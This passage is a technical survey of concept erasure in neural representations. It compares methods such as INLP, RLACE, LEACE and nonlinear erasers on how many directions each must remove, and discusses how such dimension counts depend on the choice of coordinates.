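In an experiment posted to an online forum, a researcher made the same comparison in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using vectors taken between layers 23 and 24 of 48. The inputs were sentences about men and sentences about women, which a linear classifier could tell apart with 95% accuracy. After the researcher removed the classifier's own direction, a new classifier still reached 90%. Removing one RLACE direction instead lowered accuracy to about 50%.

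Both edits had rank one, so their results differed only because they removed different directions. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.6. If the RLACE direction was close to the difference between the class means, as the theory predicts, then removing the classifier's direction left √(1 − 0.6²), or 80%, of that difference.

The experimenter at first drew the wrong conclusion because the titles of two plots were swapped, which reversed the results for the RLACE direction and the classifier's direction. The corrected plots showed men and women cleanly separated but not far apart along the classifier's direction, and values that differed by much more along the RLACE direction. A later edit credited the 2022 paper by Haghighatkhah and colleagues with a satisfying explanation, which is that a classifier's boundary need not be perpendicular to the line between the two groups'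 means.

Removing the classifier's direction changed almost nothing in the text GPT-2 wrote, while removing the RLACE direction sometimes made it write "she" where "he" was appropriate. This evidence is thin, with only three completions for each prompt. The experimenter found the same pattern for left-wing and right-wing politics. In GPT-Neo-125M, a smaller model, the values along the RLACE direction were extremely large, and removing it impaired the model's writing on every theme. A big change in behaviour can therefore come from damaging the model in ways unrelated to gender, and the experimenter would not bet that RLACE had found "the concept of gender".

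Ravfogel, first author of the INLP and RLACE papers, replied that the result had surprised his team too. They had started RLACE to try to prove that INLP was optimal, but found that it was not for classification. Erasing a concept completely generally requires removing different directions from the ones that encode it most clearly. He added that INLP needs many directions even on its own training data, so the problem is not that its directions fail to generalise.

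For some objectives the two choices coincide. Ravfogel gave explained variance as an example. The direction along which the data vary most is also the one whose removal reduces the variance most, and after K removals the best remaining direction is the one with the next most variance. He also named correlation, but for orthogonal projections this requires whitened data, as the four-point example shows.

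Ravfogel also pointed out that a trained linear classifier depends only on the component of its input along its weight vector w. Deleting all directions orthogonal to w would leave its accuracy unchanged, so we can't tell from its accuracy what information those directions contain.

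## Whether the number of removed directions measures the size of a concept

INLP removes far more directions than linear guardedness requires, so its count is a poor estimate of the guarding rank. Researchers have also used the count to estimate how many dimensions a model uses to represent a concept. They reason that if new classifiers can still predict the concept after each removal, the model must represent it along many independent dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues interpreted their gender results this way, writing of "dozens to hundreds" of directions, and a recent study of video models draws a similar conclusion about motion.

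### Dozens of directions for a moving ball

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of networks that turn video clips into vectors. They tested whether these networks store speed and direction as a few compact variables, as a physics simulator does. Many of the tests used 392 simulated clips of a ball moving in a straight line, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions.

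They estimated the dimensionality of each variable by running a version of INLP until a new probe did little better than chance. The probe for direction predicted the sine and cosine of the angle, so each round removed two weight vectors, and they took the dimension to be twice the number of rounds. They report 40 to 50 dimensions for direction about a third of the way through the network, and up to 80 near the output. They report about 20 dimensions for the distinction between physically possible and impossible events.

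The guarding ranks are much lower. Possible versus impossible is a binary concept, so removing one direction is enough. Erasing a sine and a cosine under squared error requires removing at most two directions, and erasing the eight directions of motion, treated as classes, requires removing at most seven.

The counts also vary with the procedure. For layer 8 of one V-JEPA 2 model, one analysis lists 136 dimensions for the concept of direction, while another, on a subset of the clips, stopped after 25 probes, or 50 dimensions. For the last four layers, the first analysis lists 400 dimensions, more than the number of clips. If each clip supplied one vector, the data could not have varied in that many directions.

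Joseph and colleagues had other evidence that the representation of motion direction is spread over more than two dimensions. Individual neurons respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and their preferred directions cover the whole circle. A circle fits in two dimensions, but changing the vectors only within the circle's plane did not effectively change the direction of motion that a probe decoded from them.

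Probe accuracy also rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern over successive rounds, which they attribute to pairs of sine and cosine features. This explanation is doubtful because each round removes both a sine and a cosine direction. A projection also cannot improve the best linear fit to a training set, so the rises must come from imperfect training or from testing on clips outside that set.

The most direct evidence is a steering experiment. The researchers edited vectors so that every probe in a series would output 90° for the motion, then tested the edited vectors with a separate probe trained on other clips. The separate probe's outputs went from an average of 82.9° away from 90° to 11.9° away when the series had 20 probes, but stayed more than 50° away on average when it had one to five.

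This shows that the 20 probes' directions jointly control a linear probe's output, but it doesn't show that steering needs that many. If we subtract the average 180° vector from the average 90° vector and add the result to every 180° clip, the two groups have the same mean, so every linear probe gives them the same average output. The eight means differ along at most seven directions, compared with up to 40 for 20 probes. Probe weights are probably inefficient for steering for the same reason they are inefficient for erasure.

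### Several quantities called dimension

Jin and colleagues accept the tuning and steering results as evidence about the model in its own coordinates, but they object to treating the number of erasure rounds as a dimension of the concept. They distinguish several quantities that researchers might have in mind, and construct an example in which only the quantities that come from the erasure procedure change.

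Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, and let the label be +1 if S is positive and −1 otherwise. The representation is

X = (S + aN, N),

where a is a fixed number. If a = 0, the two coordinates are simply S and N. Any other value shears the representation, sliding each point sideways by a multiple of its second coordinate. No information is lost, since subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first recovers S.

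| Quantity | What it counts | a = 0 | a ≠ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Hidden variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient dimension | Fewest linear coordinates of X that carry everything X says about the label | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-covariance rank | Independent differences between class means | 1 | 1 |
| Guarding rank | Fewest directions an edit must change to meet a stated standard | 1 | 1 |
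| Iteration count | Rounds of erasure before the procedure stops | 1 | 2 |
| Cumulative edit rank | Rank of I − P for all the rounds together | 1 | 2 |

The sufficient dimension is the smallest r for which there is a d-by-r matrix B such that the label is independent of X given BᵀX. Here r = 1 is enough, because X_1 − aX_2 equals S and S determines the label.

The guarding rank is one even if we require complete statistical independence, which is stricter than linear guardedness. The class means differ only along (1, 0), because N has the same mean in both classes. Deleting the first coordinate leaves only N, which is independent of the label.

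INLP with least squares instead removes the regression weights, which are proportional to (1, −a). If a = 0, these point along the difference between the class means, and one round is enough. Otherwise the projection leaves the direction (a, 1), along which the data are proportional to

aS + (1 + a²)N.

This still covaries with the label, so a second round deletes the only remaining dimension. Jin and colleagues prove that the count rises from one to two for every non-zero a, with or without a ridge penalty on the size of the weights.

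The change can be too small to notice. Without a penalty, the share of the label's variance that a regression can explain after round one is

R² = (2/π)a² / [a² + (a² + 1)²].

It is greatest at a = 1, where it is 12.7%, compared with 63.7% before erasure. At a = 0.1 it is only 0.6%. The exact count is still two, but a stopping rule that ignored such weak predictions would give one.

The same thing happens when the probe has two outputs, as in the video study. Let S and N each be a pair of independent normal variables, and let the probe predict both coordinates of S. One round removes two directions when a = 0, but for any other a, two rounds remove all four dimensions of the representation. The sufficient dimension and guarding rank are still two.

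The discrepancy was larger in an eight-dimensional version, where the sufficient dimension was again two. The procedure, which removed one direction per round, stopped after two rounds when the coordinates were only rotated, but it ran all eight rounds in each of 200 versions where some directions were stretched more than others.

If one layer's vectors are sheared and the next layer's weights undo the shear, the network's outputs stay the same, but INLP may remove a different number of directions. Jin and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad class of models, predictions determine the representation only up to an invertible linear map.

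Many networks apply nonlinear functions to each coordinate separately, so a network's own coordinates are not arbitrary. That is a good reason to study the geometry in those coordinates, and Jin and colleagues allow for it. But the count then describes a concept relative to one coordinate system and one procedure, and another network that makes identical predictions may have a different count.

### When the count does not change

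The number of directions INLP removes changes under a shear because INLP uses perpendicular projections, and a shear changes which directions are perpendicular. Rotations preserve angles, so they don't change the number.

Jin and colleagues prove that the count also stays the same under any other invertible linear map if the experimenter adjusts how angles are measured accordingly. A positive-definite matrix G can define the inner product of two weight vectors w and v as wᵀGv, and the vectors are perpendicular when this is zero. If representations are written as rows and A maps the old ones to the new ones, then G must become AᵀGA. The probe, any penalty on its weights, and the rule for breaking ties must also change to match. Every round then removes the same information in both coordinate systems, and the edit rank and stopping time are the same.

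The covariance matrix Σ_XX changes in the required way, so it is a natural choice of G. With this choice and unpenalised least squares, the first round becomes LEACE, which makes the class means equal, so the loop stops after removing rank(Σ_XZ) directions. This count does not depend on the coordinates, but it is just the guarding rank.

The theorem also covers other choices of G, which can give different counts. Jin and colleagues warn against treating covariance as the only geometry that reveals meaning. Common ways of stabilising a covariance estimate, such as blending it with the identity matrix, also generally break the invariance.

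### Six rounds in a space of four dimensions

The theorems assume exact regression on unlimited data. Jin and colleagues therefore tested the training and stopping rules from the video study on artificial data. They drew random angles θ, set S = (sin θ, cos θ), drew noise N of equal variance, and formed the four-dimensional representation (S + aN, N). The procedure counted a round only if its probe had an R² of at least 0.1 on held-out data and an average error of at most 80°.

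With 4,000 samples and no shear, all 20 runs stopped after one round. They also stopped after one round at a shear of a = 0.25, where too little of the signal remained to pass the threshold. At each of the five larger shears, from 0.5 to 2, every run went through at least two rounds. At a = 1, the average was 5.75 rounds, even though the researchers capped runs at eight rounds, which cut off two that were still passing the test.

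The video study counts two dimensions per round, so 5.75 rounds would amount to 11.5 dimensions, but the representation has only four. The rounds must therefore have overlapped. The edits reached a rank of four while about two dimensions of the output survived. This is impossible for a projection, because its edit rank and output rank add up to the representation's dimension d, which is four here.

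The optimiser is the likely cause. The proof that each INLP round removes a new direction assumes ordinary gradient descent from zero weights. The video study used Adam, which rescales the step for each coordinate, so the weights can point partly along directions that earlier rounds removed. Projecting out such a weight vector removes only some of the information the probe used. The dimension counts reported for the ball's motion may be inflated in the same way.

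Small samples can also inflate the count. With 500 samples, 45% of the runs without a shear passed a second round. With 1,000 samples, none of the runs without a shear passed, while 15 of 20 runs at a = 1 did.

### Stretching the vectors of V-JEPA 2

Jin and colleagues also tested whether the choice of coordinates matters for vectors from a real model, V-JEPA 2. The vectors represented photographs labelled by whether a hand was touching an object. They applied invertible maps to these vectors that stretched some directions more than others, rescaled each coordinate to variance one, and removed ten directions. After undoing the maps, they measured how well a linear classifier could still detect contact.

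The score in the table is the probability that the classifier ranks a random photograph with contact above a random one without, so 0.5 is chance. The stretch is the ratio of the largest stretching factor in any direction to the smallest.

| Stretch | Score after removing ten directions |
|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.666 |
| 3 | 0.673 |
| 5 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 0.791 |
| 100 | 0.853 |
| 1,000 | 0.840 |

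Even a stretch of two made the same number of removals less effective, although the 95% interval for the difference, 0.008 to 0.134, nearly includes zero. Twenty rotations made no difference. Erasure based on the exact covariance matrix gave 0.518 after ten removals, regardless of the stretch.

These tests used only 200 validation photographs, which the researchers had already used to choose the layer and the classifier's settings. Another check used only training photographs and tuned a new classifier after each edit. Its score before erasure was 0.822. Ten removals lowered it to 0.665 in the original coordinates and to 0.776, on average, with a stretch of ten. The stretched version scored higher in all 25 comparisons.

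The stretches are artificial, so they show that the results can depend on coordinates, but not how much real networks differ. The choice of geometry also made a large difference on the unstretched vectors. When Jin and colleagues tuned a classifier after each removal, it scored 0.827 after one perpendicular projection and 0.586 after one projection based on a stabilised covariance estimate.

This doesn't prove that V-JEPA 2 represents a ball's direction compactly. Jin and colleagues did not analyse the vectors from the video study, where direction may well occupy dozens of dimensions. We can't determine this from the number of rounds, because the same procedure can return a high count for a concept with a sufficient dimension of two.

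### A concept that takes no directions to erase

The k − 1 bound also does not imply that a concept with k classes has k − 1 dimensions, or that a binary concept is always one-dimensional.

As a counterexample, let S_1 and S_2 be independent standard normal variables, let X = (S_1, S_2), and let the label be the sign of S_1 × S_2. The label is +1 in the upper right and lower left quadrants and −1 in the other two. Reversing the signs of both coordinates leaves the label unchanged, so each class is symmetric around zero and has mean zero. The guarding rank under the convex-loss standard is therefore zero. INLP with exact least squares would find zero weights and stop before removing anything.

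Yet X determines the label, and the sufficient dimension is two because one linear coordinate of X is not enough. Knowing one coordinate places the point on a line, and unless that line passes through the origin, it crosses neighbouring quadrants with opposite labels.

The gap between the guarding rank and the sufficient dimension can be arbitrarily large. If the label is the sign of a product of m such variables, the sufficient dimension is m. Reversing the signs of any two variables doesn't change the label, so the class means are still equal and the guarding rank is zero.

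Under the older, accuracy-based standard, even the two-variable concept is not guarded. A linear classifier that predicts +1 when S_1 + S_2 exceeds about 0.95, and −1 otherwise, is right 62.5% of the time, because points where this sum is large mostly lie in the upper right quadrant.

Statisticians face the same difficulty when they estimate sufficient dimensions. Sliced inverse regression groups the data by label and finds directions along which the group means differ. *Simple response and predictor transformations to adjust for symmetric dependency in dimension reduction for visualization* (2014) explains that this method fails when the dependence is symmetric. Sliced average variance estimation avoids the problem by comparing the groups' covariance matrices, though it sometimes needs large samples.

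*Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021) gives conditions under which the directions found this way belong to the smallest sufficient subspace. Normally distributed data satisfy these conditions. In the two-variable example, the correlation between S_1 and S_2 is 2/π (about 0.64) in the class labelled +1 and −2/π in the other. Comparing the covariance matrices therefore reveals both dimensions, neither of which can be found by comparing the means.

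The guarding rank can also exceed the sufficient dimension. Suppose S takes the values −1, 0 and 1, each value is its own class, and the representation is (S, S²). The first coordinate determines the class, so the sufficient dimension is one. But the class means are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which form a triangle, so linear guardedness requires removing two directions. Removing only the first coordinate leaves S², which still separates the class S = 0 from the other two.

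### Two directions that both predict gender

Two methods can find different subspaces even when they agree on the number of dimensions. Naowarat and colleagues compared several methods of finding the gender and profession subspaces in BERT's vectors for the *Bias in Bios* biographies. They trained one classifier on the part of each vector inside the subspace and another on the part outside it. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

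| Method | Gender, inside | Gender, outside | Profession, inside | Profession, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 |
| Cross-covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 |
| Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 53.4 | 74.3 |

For comparison, the full vectors give 99.1% for gender and 74.7% for profession, and the majority guess gives 53.5% and 30.0%.

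Logistic regression and LEACE each find one dimension that predicts gender about as well as the full vectors do. Judged by that test alone, either could be "the gender direction", but only LEACE leaves little outside it for a linear classifier to use. (The 58.6% is above the majority rate because the researchers estimated the subspaces on different biographies.)

For example, suppose a representation is (S + E_1, S + E_2), where S determines gender and E_1 and E_2 are small independent errors of equal variance. Either coordinate predicts gender well, so after one is deleted, gender can still be predicted from the other. The class means differ along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves only the difference between the two errors, which carries no information about gender.

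LEACE's accuracy inside the subspace matches that of discriminant analysis, and its accuracy outside matches that of cross-covariance, as its formula implies.

Naowarat and colleagues also found that subspaces for different concepts can overlap. A classifier predicted gender with 73.4% accuracy from the profession subspace found with LEACE, and removing that subspace lowered gender accuracy from 99.1% to 84.9%. Removing the profession subspace found with logistic regression did not lower gender accuracy. Adding up the dimensions assigned to each concept therefore doesn't show how a model divides its space among them.

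Accuracy became an even less informative way to choose a subspace after the model was fine-tuned to predict professions. Random subspaces with as many directions as there were professions averaged 84.1% accuracy, the same as the full vectors.

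## What stronger forms of erasure cost in directions

Removing rank(Σ_XZ) directions, at most k − 1, stops every linear predictor from beating a constant guess under a convex loss. Many people who erase concepts need a stronger guarantee. An employer may care how often a classifier guesses an applicant's gender correctly, or whether it can guess gender among nurses alone, and an attacker can use a neural network. Some of these stronger guarantees require removing a few more directions, while others can require deleting the whole vector.

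### Accuracy and ranking

Suppose a representation is a single number. Class A has 99 inputs at +1 and one at −99, and class B has 99 at −1 and one at +99. Both classes have mean zero, so the guarding rank under convex losses is zero and LEACE would leave the data unchanged. Yet a classifier that assigns positive numbers to class A classifies 198 of the 200 inputs correctly, or 99%. Only deleting the number brings accuracy down to 50%.

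Equal class means also do not make every linear score uninformative under AUROC, as He and colleagues point out. AUROC is the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. On the same data, a linear score has an AUROC of 0.99², or about 0.98. Yet an auditor who trained a linear probe to the optimum of the logistic loss on these 200 inputs would miss this and measure an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

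Projecting out the difference between the Tukey medians works here. The median of class A is +1, because 99 of its points lie at or above that value and all 100 lie at or below it. The median of class B is −1, so the projection deletes the only dimension. Haghighatkhah and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the number of errors any linear classifier makes after this projection. The projection makes the two medians coincide. Shifting a classifier's boundary to pass through that common point leaves each class with at least as many points on the wrong side as its median's depth. Shifting the boundary back can correct the errors in only one class, so the number of errors is at least the smaller of the two depths. In this example, the bound guarantees at least 99 errors, and the actual number is 100.

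In many dimensions, even the best single projection may not stop a linear classifier from separating two classes almost perfectly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues construct a dataset in d dimensions in which one class forms d equal clusters at the corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle if d = 3. The other class, which is at least as large, forms one tight cluster far away along the remaining axis. Unless the projection removes almost exactly that axis, a linear classifier can still separate the classes perfectly. If it does, the distant cluster lands in the plane of the triangle, where a straight line can separate it from all but one of the corners. If the first class has m points, the best classifier makes at most m/d errors, rounded up, which is at most ten errors for 7,680 points in BERT's 768 dimensions.

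Mean Projection removes the distant axis and moves the lone cluster to the centre of the simplex. The class means are then equal, so removing one direction is enough under convex losses. But if both classes have 7,680 points, a linear classifier is still more than 99.9% accurate.

Only removing every direction fully solves the problem. Suppose the classes are equally large and all points in the lone cluster coincide. Any linear score that remains after the erasure gives at least one corner a different value from the lone cluster. A threshold between those two values classifies that corner and the whole lone cluster correctly, so accuracy exceeds 50%. The guarding rank is therefore one under convex losses and d under accuracy, so no bound that depends only on k can hold for accuracy.

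Erasing a concept from real vectors is evidently much easier, since removing one direction brought linear accuracy close to the majority rate on both the GloVe words and the biographies.

### Classifiers trained on the erased vectors

People usually erase a concept from vectors before using them for something else, such as predicting whether a review is positive. The predictions of a classifier trained on the erased vectors might reveal the concept, even if no linear predictor can recover it from the vectors themselves. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) study this problem for log-linear models in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. These models compute linear scores and convert them into probabilities with the softmax formula used in cross-entropy training.

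They prove that if the new task has only two classes, its predicted label reveals no more about a binary concept than the guardedness standard allows. The proof considers only predictors of the concept that output one of two values, such as probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, depending on which side of a threshold a linear score falls. A guess based on the predicted label is then also a threshold on a linear score of the vector, so the standard already covers it.

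That restriction is necessary. In the 200-input example, the vectors guard the class under ordinary cross-entropy, but a downstream classifier that labels inputs by their sign reveals the class 99% of the time. Predictors with two outputs can use the same threshold on the original vectors, so these data do not meet the theorem's condition.

With more than two classes, the predictions can reveal a concept completely. Suppose four equally common clusters lie at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the concept is positive in the first and third. Both concept classes have mean zero, so the guarding rank is zero. Suppose also that a model is trained to predict an input's cluster, and that its weights for each cluster are three times the cluster's position. At (1, 1), the scores are 6, 0, −6 and 0, and softmax gives the first cluster a probability of about 99.5%. A second linear layer can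 add the probabilities of the first and third clusters, which gives nearly one where the concept is positive and nearly zero elsewhere.

A linear predictor could not have recovered the concept from the scores themselves, because they are linear in the vector. Softmax is not linear, which earlier work had overlooked. Elazar and colleagues, for example, reasoned that BERT's final word-prediction layer could not recover an erased property because it is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version of the four-cluster result. If flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept, a log-linear model with enough classes can recover the concept almost perfectly.

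In the four-cluster example, removing one direction, the first coordinate, prevents this because the second coordinate is +1 or −1 equally often for both values of the concept. Removing the direction (1, 1) would not work, because the positive clusters would land at zero and the negative ones on either side of it. A downstream model with more classes can divide the space more finely, so protecting against all such models nearly requires the vectors to be statistically independent of the concept.

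### Guarding a concept within subgroups

Equal means across the whole population do not imply equal means among nurses or among surgeons. Suppose the population has m groups, and let Σ_g be the cross-covariance matrix computed within group g. An eraser guards the concept in every group if and only if

PΣ_g = 0 for g = 1, …, m.

Each Σ_g has rank at most k − 1, so placing all m matrices side by side gives a matrix of rank at most m(k − 1). The argument for a single matrix also applies here, so the smallest possible edit rank equals the rank of the combined matrix. Coding every combination of group and label as a separate class would allow a rank of up to mk − 1. The additional m − 1 directions distinguish the groups from each other, and guarding a concept within groups does not require removing them.

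Joint coding would raise the limit for gender within the 28 professions of the biographies from 28 directions to 55. The per-profession version of INLP ran for 100 rounds on the simplest text representation, a record of which words occur. On the same representation, the 28 mean projections of Haghighatkhah and colleagues reduced the gap between women's and men's rates of correct classification to 0.001, compared with 0.111 for INLP. Profession accuracy was almost the same, at 76.7% and 77.1%.

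#### When the two guarantees conflict

Guarding a concept within groups does not guard it across the whole population. He and colleagues show why with the hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays. Recipients are allowed to detect a collapsed lung (W) but not a chest tube (Z), and the two are strongly associated. In the dataset of 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, about 39% of patients with a collapsed lung have a tube, compared with about 1% of the others.

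Let q be the proportion of X-rays with a collapsed lung. For each value w of the diagnosis, let c_w be the covariance between the vectors and the tube label within that group, ν_w the group's average vector, and ρ_w its proportion of tubes. Then

Σ_XZ = (1 − q)c_0 + qc_1 + q(1 − q)(ρ_1 − ρ_0)(ν_1 − ν_0).

The first two terms come from differences within the groups. The last arises because the diagnosis itself is evidence of a tube. Deleting c_0 and c_1 takes at most two directions and leaves the last term. Deleting the last term too may take a third direction, ν_1 − ν_0, but this also makes the average vectors of patients with and without a collapsed lung equal. He and colleagues conclude that no eraser can guard an associated attribute both overall and within groups while keeping a linear signal for the task.

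Their eraser, TC-LEACE, applies LEACE to the two within-group covariances. They compared it with ordinary LEACE on vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The scores below are AUROCs on new patients. The attackers that try to detect tubes are also given the diagnosis.

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed | 0 | 1 | at most 2 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
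| Tube within diagnosis groups, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE removed up to two directions but did much less damage to the diagnosis than LEACE, which removed one. LEACE's direction includes much of the difference between the two diagnoses, while TC-LEACE targets only differences between patients with the same diagnosis.

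TC-LEACE protected tube status no better than LEACE on new patients, although it guarantees better protection on the data used to fit it. This is probably because only about 100 patients in each fitting set had a tube but no collapsed lung, which is very few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. When the researchers fitted the erasers to the released vectors themselves, a linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

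Removing the second direction does slight harm where it is not needed. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, TC-LEACE preserved the task clearly better than LEACE only where the attributes were strongly associated. In the most weakly associated third of the pairs, it did worse than LEACE on one component of the loss, by less than 0.001.

An erased representation can be independent of Z across the population and still reveal Z within subgroups. Suppose W and Z are independent fair coin flips, and the erased representation is 1 if exactly one of them is heads and 0 otherwise. The representation alone gives no information about Z, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly.

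### How many directions a nonlinear guarantee needs

A nonlinear predictor can use any difference between the classes, including differences in spread, and linear erasure leaves most of these differences in place. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found that a nonlinear classifier could still identify gender with more than 99% accuracy after a linear eraser had removed one direction. In the face photographs, where LEACE also removed one direction for each attribute, linear attackers scored an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554 on new images, depending on the model, while small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903.

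To stop every nonlinear predictor, a linear eraser must at least give the two classes of a binary concept equal covariance matrices. If P is the eraser's matrix and D is the difference between the class covariance matrices before erasure, this means PDPᵀ = 0. Suppose D has p positive eigenvalues and n negative ones. Then the eraser must remove at least as many directions as the larger of p and n. If it removed fewer than p, it would keep more than d − p of the d dimensions. Two subspaces whose dimensions add up to more than d must overlap, so at least one surviving linear score would have a weight vector that is a combination of the p eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. That score would have a higher variance in one class than in the other. The same argument applies to the n negative eigenvalues.

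If the covariance matrices differ along every eigenvector of D, then p + n = d, and the eraser must remove at least half of all dimensions. For a binary concept in BERT, that means at least 384 directions, compared with one for linear guardedness. If one class varies more than the other in every direction, then p = d, and the eraser must remove all d dimensions.

These counts are for exact erasure. Many of the covariance differences may be too small for a classifier to exploit, so removing fewer directions could be enough in practice.

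#### Removing a direction from nonlinear features

One way around this limit is to compute nonlinear features of the vectors and erase the concept from those. In the four-cluster example, the features could be x_1, x_2 and the product x_1x_2. The product is +1 in the positive clusters and −1 in the others, while the other two features have equal class means. The k − 1 bound applies in this feature space, where deleting the product is enough to guard the concept linearly.

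But the remaining features still include x_1 and x_2, so a neural network can multiply them to recover the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same weakness when they experimented with kernels, which are functions that compare vectors as if in a much larger feature space. Their eraser removed one direction in that space, which hid gender from classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could recover it.

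#### Matching whole distributions with LEOPARD

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, instead look for an orthogonal projection after which the classes have the same distribution. Their method, LEOPARD, uses gradient descent to minimise a distance between the distributions that is zero only if they are identical. As in RLACE, the user sets the number of directions in advance. Matching the distributions approximately may leave a difference between the means, so a variant first removes the k − 1 directions needed for linear guardedness and then searches for more to remove.

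Saillenfest and Lemberger argue that no rank is best in general, since removing more directions improves erasure but also loses more of the other information. They report state-of-the-art erasure of demographic attributes, such as gender and race, on many standard language benchmarks.

#### Erasers without a fixed set of directions

The lower bound of d/2 applies only to erasers that use the same affine map for every input. A nonlinear eraser can change each vector differently and may lose much less information. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce vectors independent of the concept, and a decoder to reconstruct the originals from these vectors and the concept labels. They prove that if both succeed perfectly, the encoded vectors keep everything except the concept. For a binary concept, the loss is then at most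 one bit per input, even where a linear eraser would have to delete hundreds of dimensions.

The proof assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of the concept, which is unrealistic for gender and profession. Training is also not guaranteed to reach perfect independence or reconstruction.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a sequence of encoders instead of one. Each makes its output less dependent on the concept while trying to keep it dependent on the original vector and, if available, the task labels. Between encoders, the method selects functions of the output that are uncorrelated with the concept but still related to the original vector and any task labels. They report better task performance than earlier methods at every level of erasure. However, the output can have a different number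 of dimensions from the input, so researchers cannot always put it back into the model to see how the model's behaviour changes.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) combines linear erasure with edits to individual vectors. Its full version, MANCE++, has three stages for a binary concept.

1. LEACE removes one direction to make the class means equal.
2. A method called CovMatch removes the two directions along which the classes' covariance matrices differ most.
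3. A small neural network learns to predict the concept, and the algorithm moves each vector a short distance to weaken the prediction. It allows movement only in directions in which similar, unedited vectors vary. This step repeats many times, and the algorithm trains a new network every eight rounds.

The first two stages remove at most three directions. The third stage has no edit rank because it does not apply a single affine map to all the vectors.

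Avitan and colleagues tested the erasers on vectors from 13 language models, with three concepts for each: gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user). After erasure, they trained a new neural network to predict the concept. The table gives the network's average accuracy above the majority rate, in percentage points, when the edit could lower accuracy on another task by at most three points. The last column counts the settings (one model with one concept) where the network was within half a point of the majority rate.

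| Eraser | Points above majority rate | Settings within the damage limit | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 | 7 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| MANCE alone | 2.0 | 39 | 20 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |

Removing two directions chosen by covariance cut the remaining leakage by about half and left less than INLP did. This is consistent with the lower bound, since the classes can still differ along the hundreds of directions that remain. Reducing leakage from 8.9 points to zero required the individual edits. When these edits could move in any direction, leakage was 9.8 points and only 30 settings stayed within the damage limit.

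The MANCE++ result is probably somewhat optimistic. Avitan and colleagues used results on the test data to choose when to stop each eraser, and the network that checked for leakage had only 128 hidden units. A larger one might recover more. Their tables are also inconsistent about Obliviator, which stays within the limit in all 39 settings in one table but in only 13 in another. The comparison with linear erasers is more reliable because the gap is so large.

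### Recovery in later layers

A guarantee that a concept has been erased from one layer's vectors does not extend to the next layer, which may be able to compute the concept again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) reports this in AION-1, a model trained on measurements and images of stars and galaxies. The study examined how AION-1 estimates a galaxy's redshift, which is the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe and indicates its distance. One useful clue is how far the galaxy's light spreads across the image.

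The model has 12 blocks, each with an attention step, which combines information from different parts of the input. The researchers used LEACE to remove one direction from the output of the first block. A linear probe could explain 90.3% of the variance in the galaxies' spatial extent before erasure and none afterwards. But immediately after the attention step in the second block, a new probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the unedited model.

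This could happen because the model represents each galaxy as 585 vectors, most of them for small patches of the image, while the probe used only their average. Suppose two patches have values s and −s, where s is the spatial extent. Their average is always zero, but if attention gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, their weighted sum is 0.5s. Attention also computes its weights nonlinearly from the vectors, so it can recover information that linear predictors cannot extract from any single vector.

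The erasure still lowered the share of variance in redshift that a linear probe could explain at the end of the network, from 91.8% to 86.5%. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by only about one point. The recovered information therefore did not fully replace what LEACE had removed.

This drop alone might understate the importance of spatial extent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the share of redshift variance explained by the model's trained prediction layer fell from 93.1% to 55.6%. The replacement also removed other details from the images, so the two results are not directly comparable.

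If only the final vectors matter, erasing the concept there takes no more than rank(Σ_XZ) directions, whatever earlier layers do. Keeping it linearly unreadable throughout the network requires repeated erasure, as in concept scrubbing, and the same bound applies to each erasure. In AION-1, even one erasure per block might be too few, because a single attention step restored the information before the rest of the block ran.

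## Estimating and choosing the rank on real data

The k − 1 bound applies to the true class means, but researchers only have estimates of them. Errors in the estimates affect both how many directions seem necessary and which ones an eraser removes. An eraser can therefore make the class means exactly equal in the data used to fit it and still leave the concept readable in new data.

### Noise pushes the rank to its maximum

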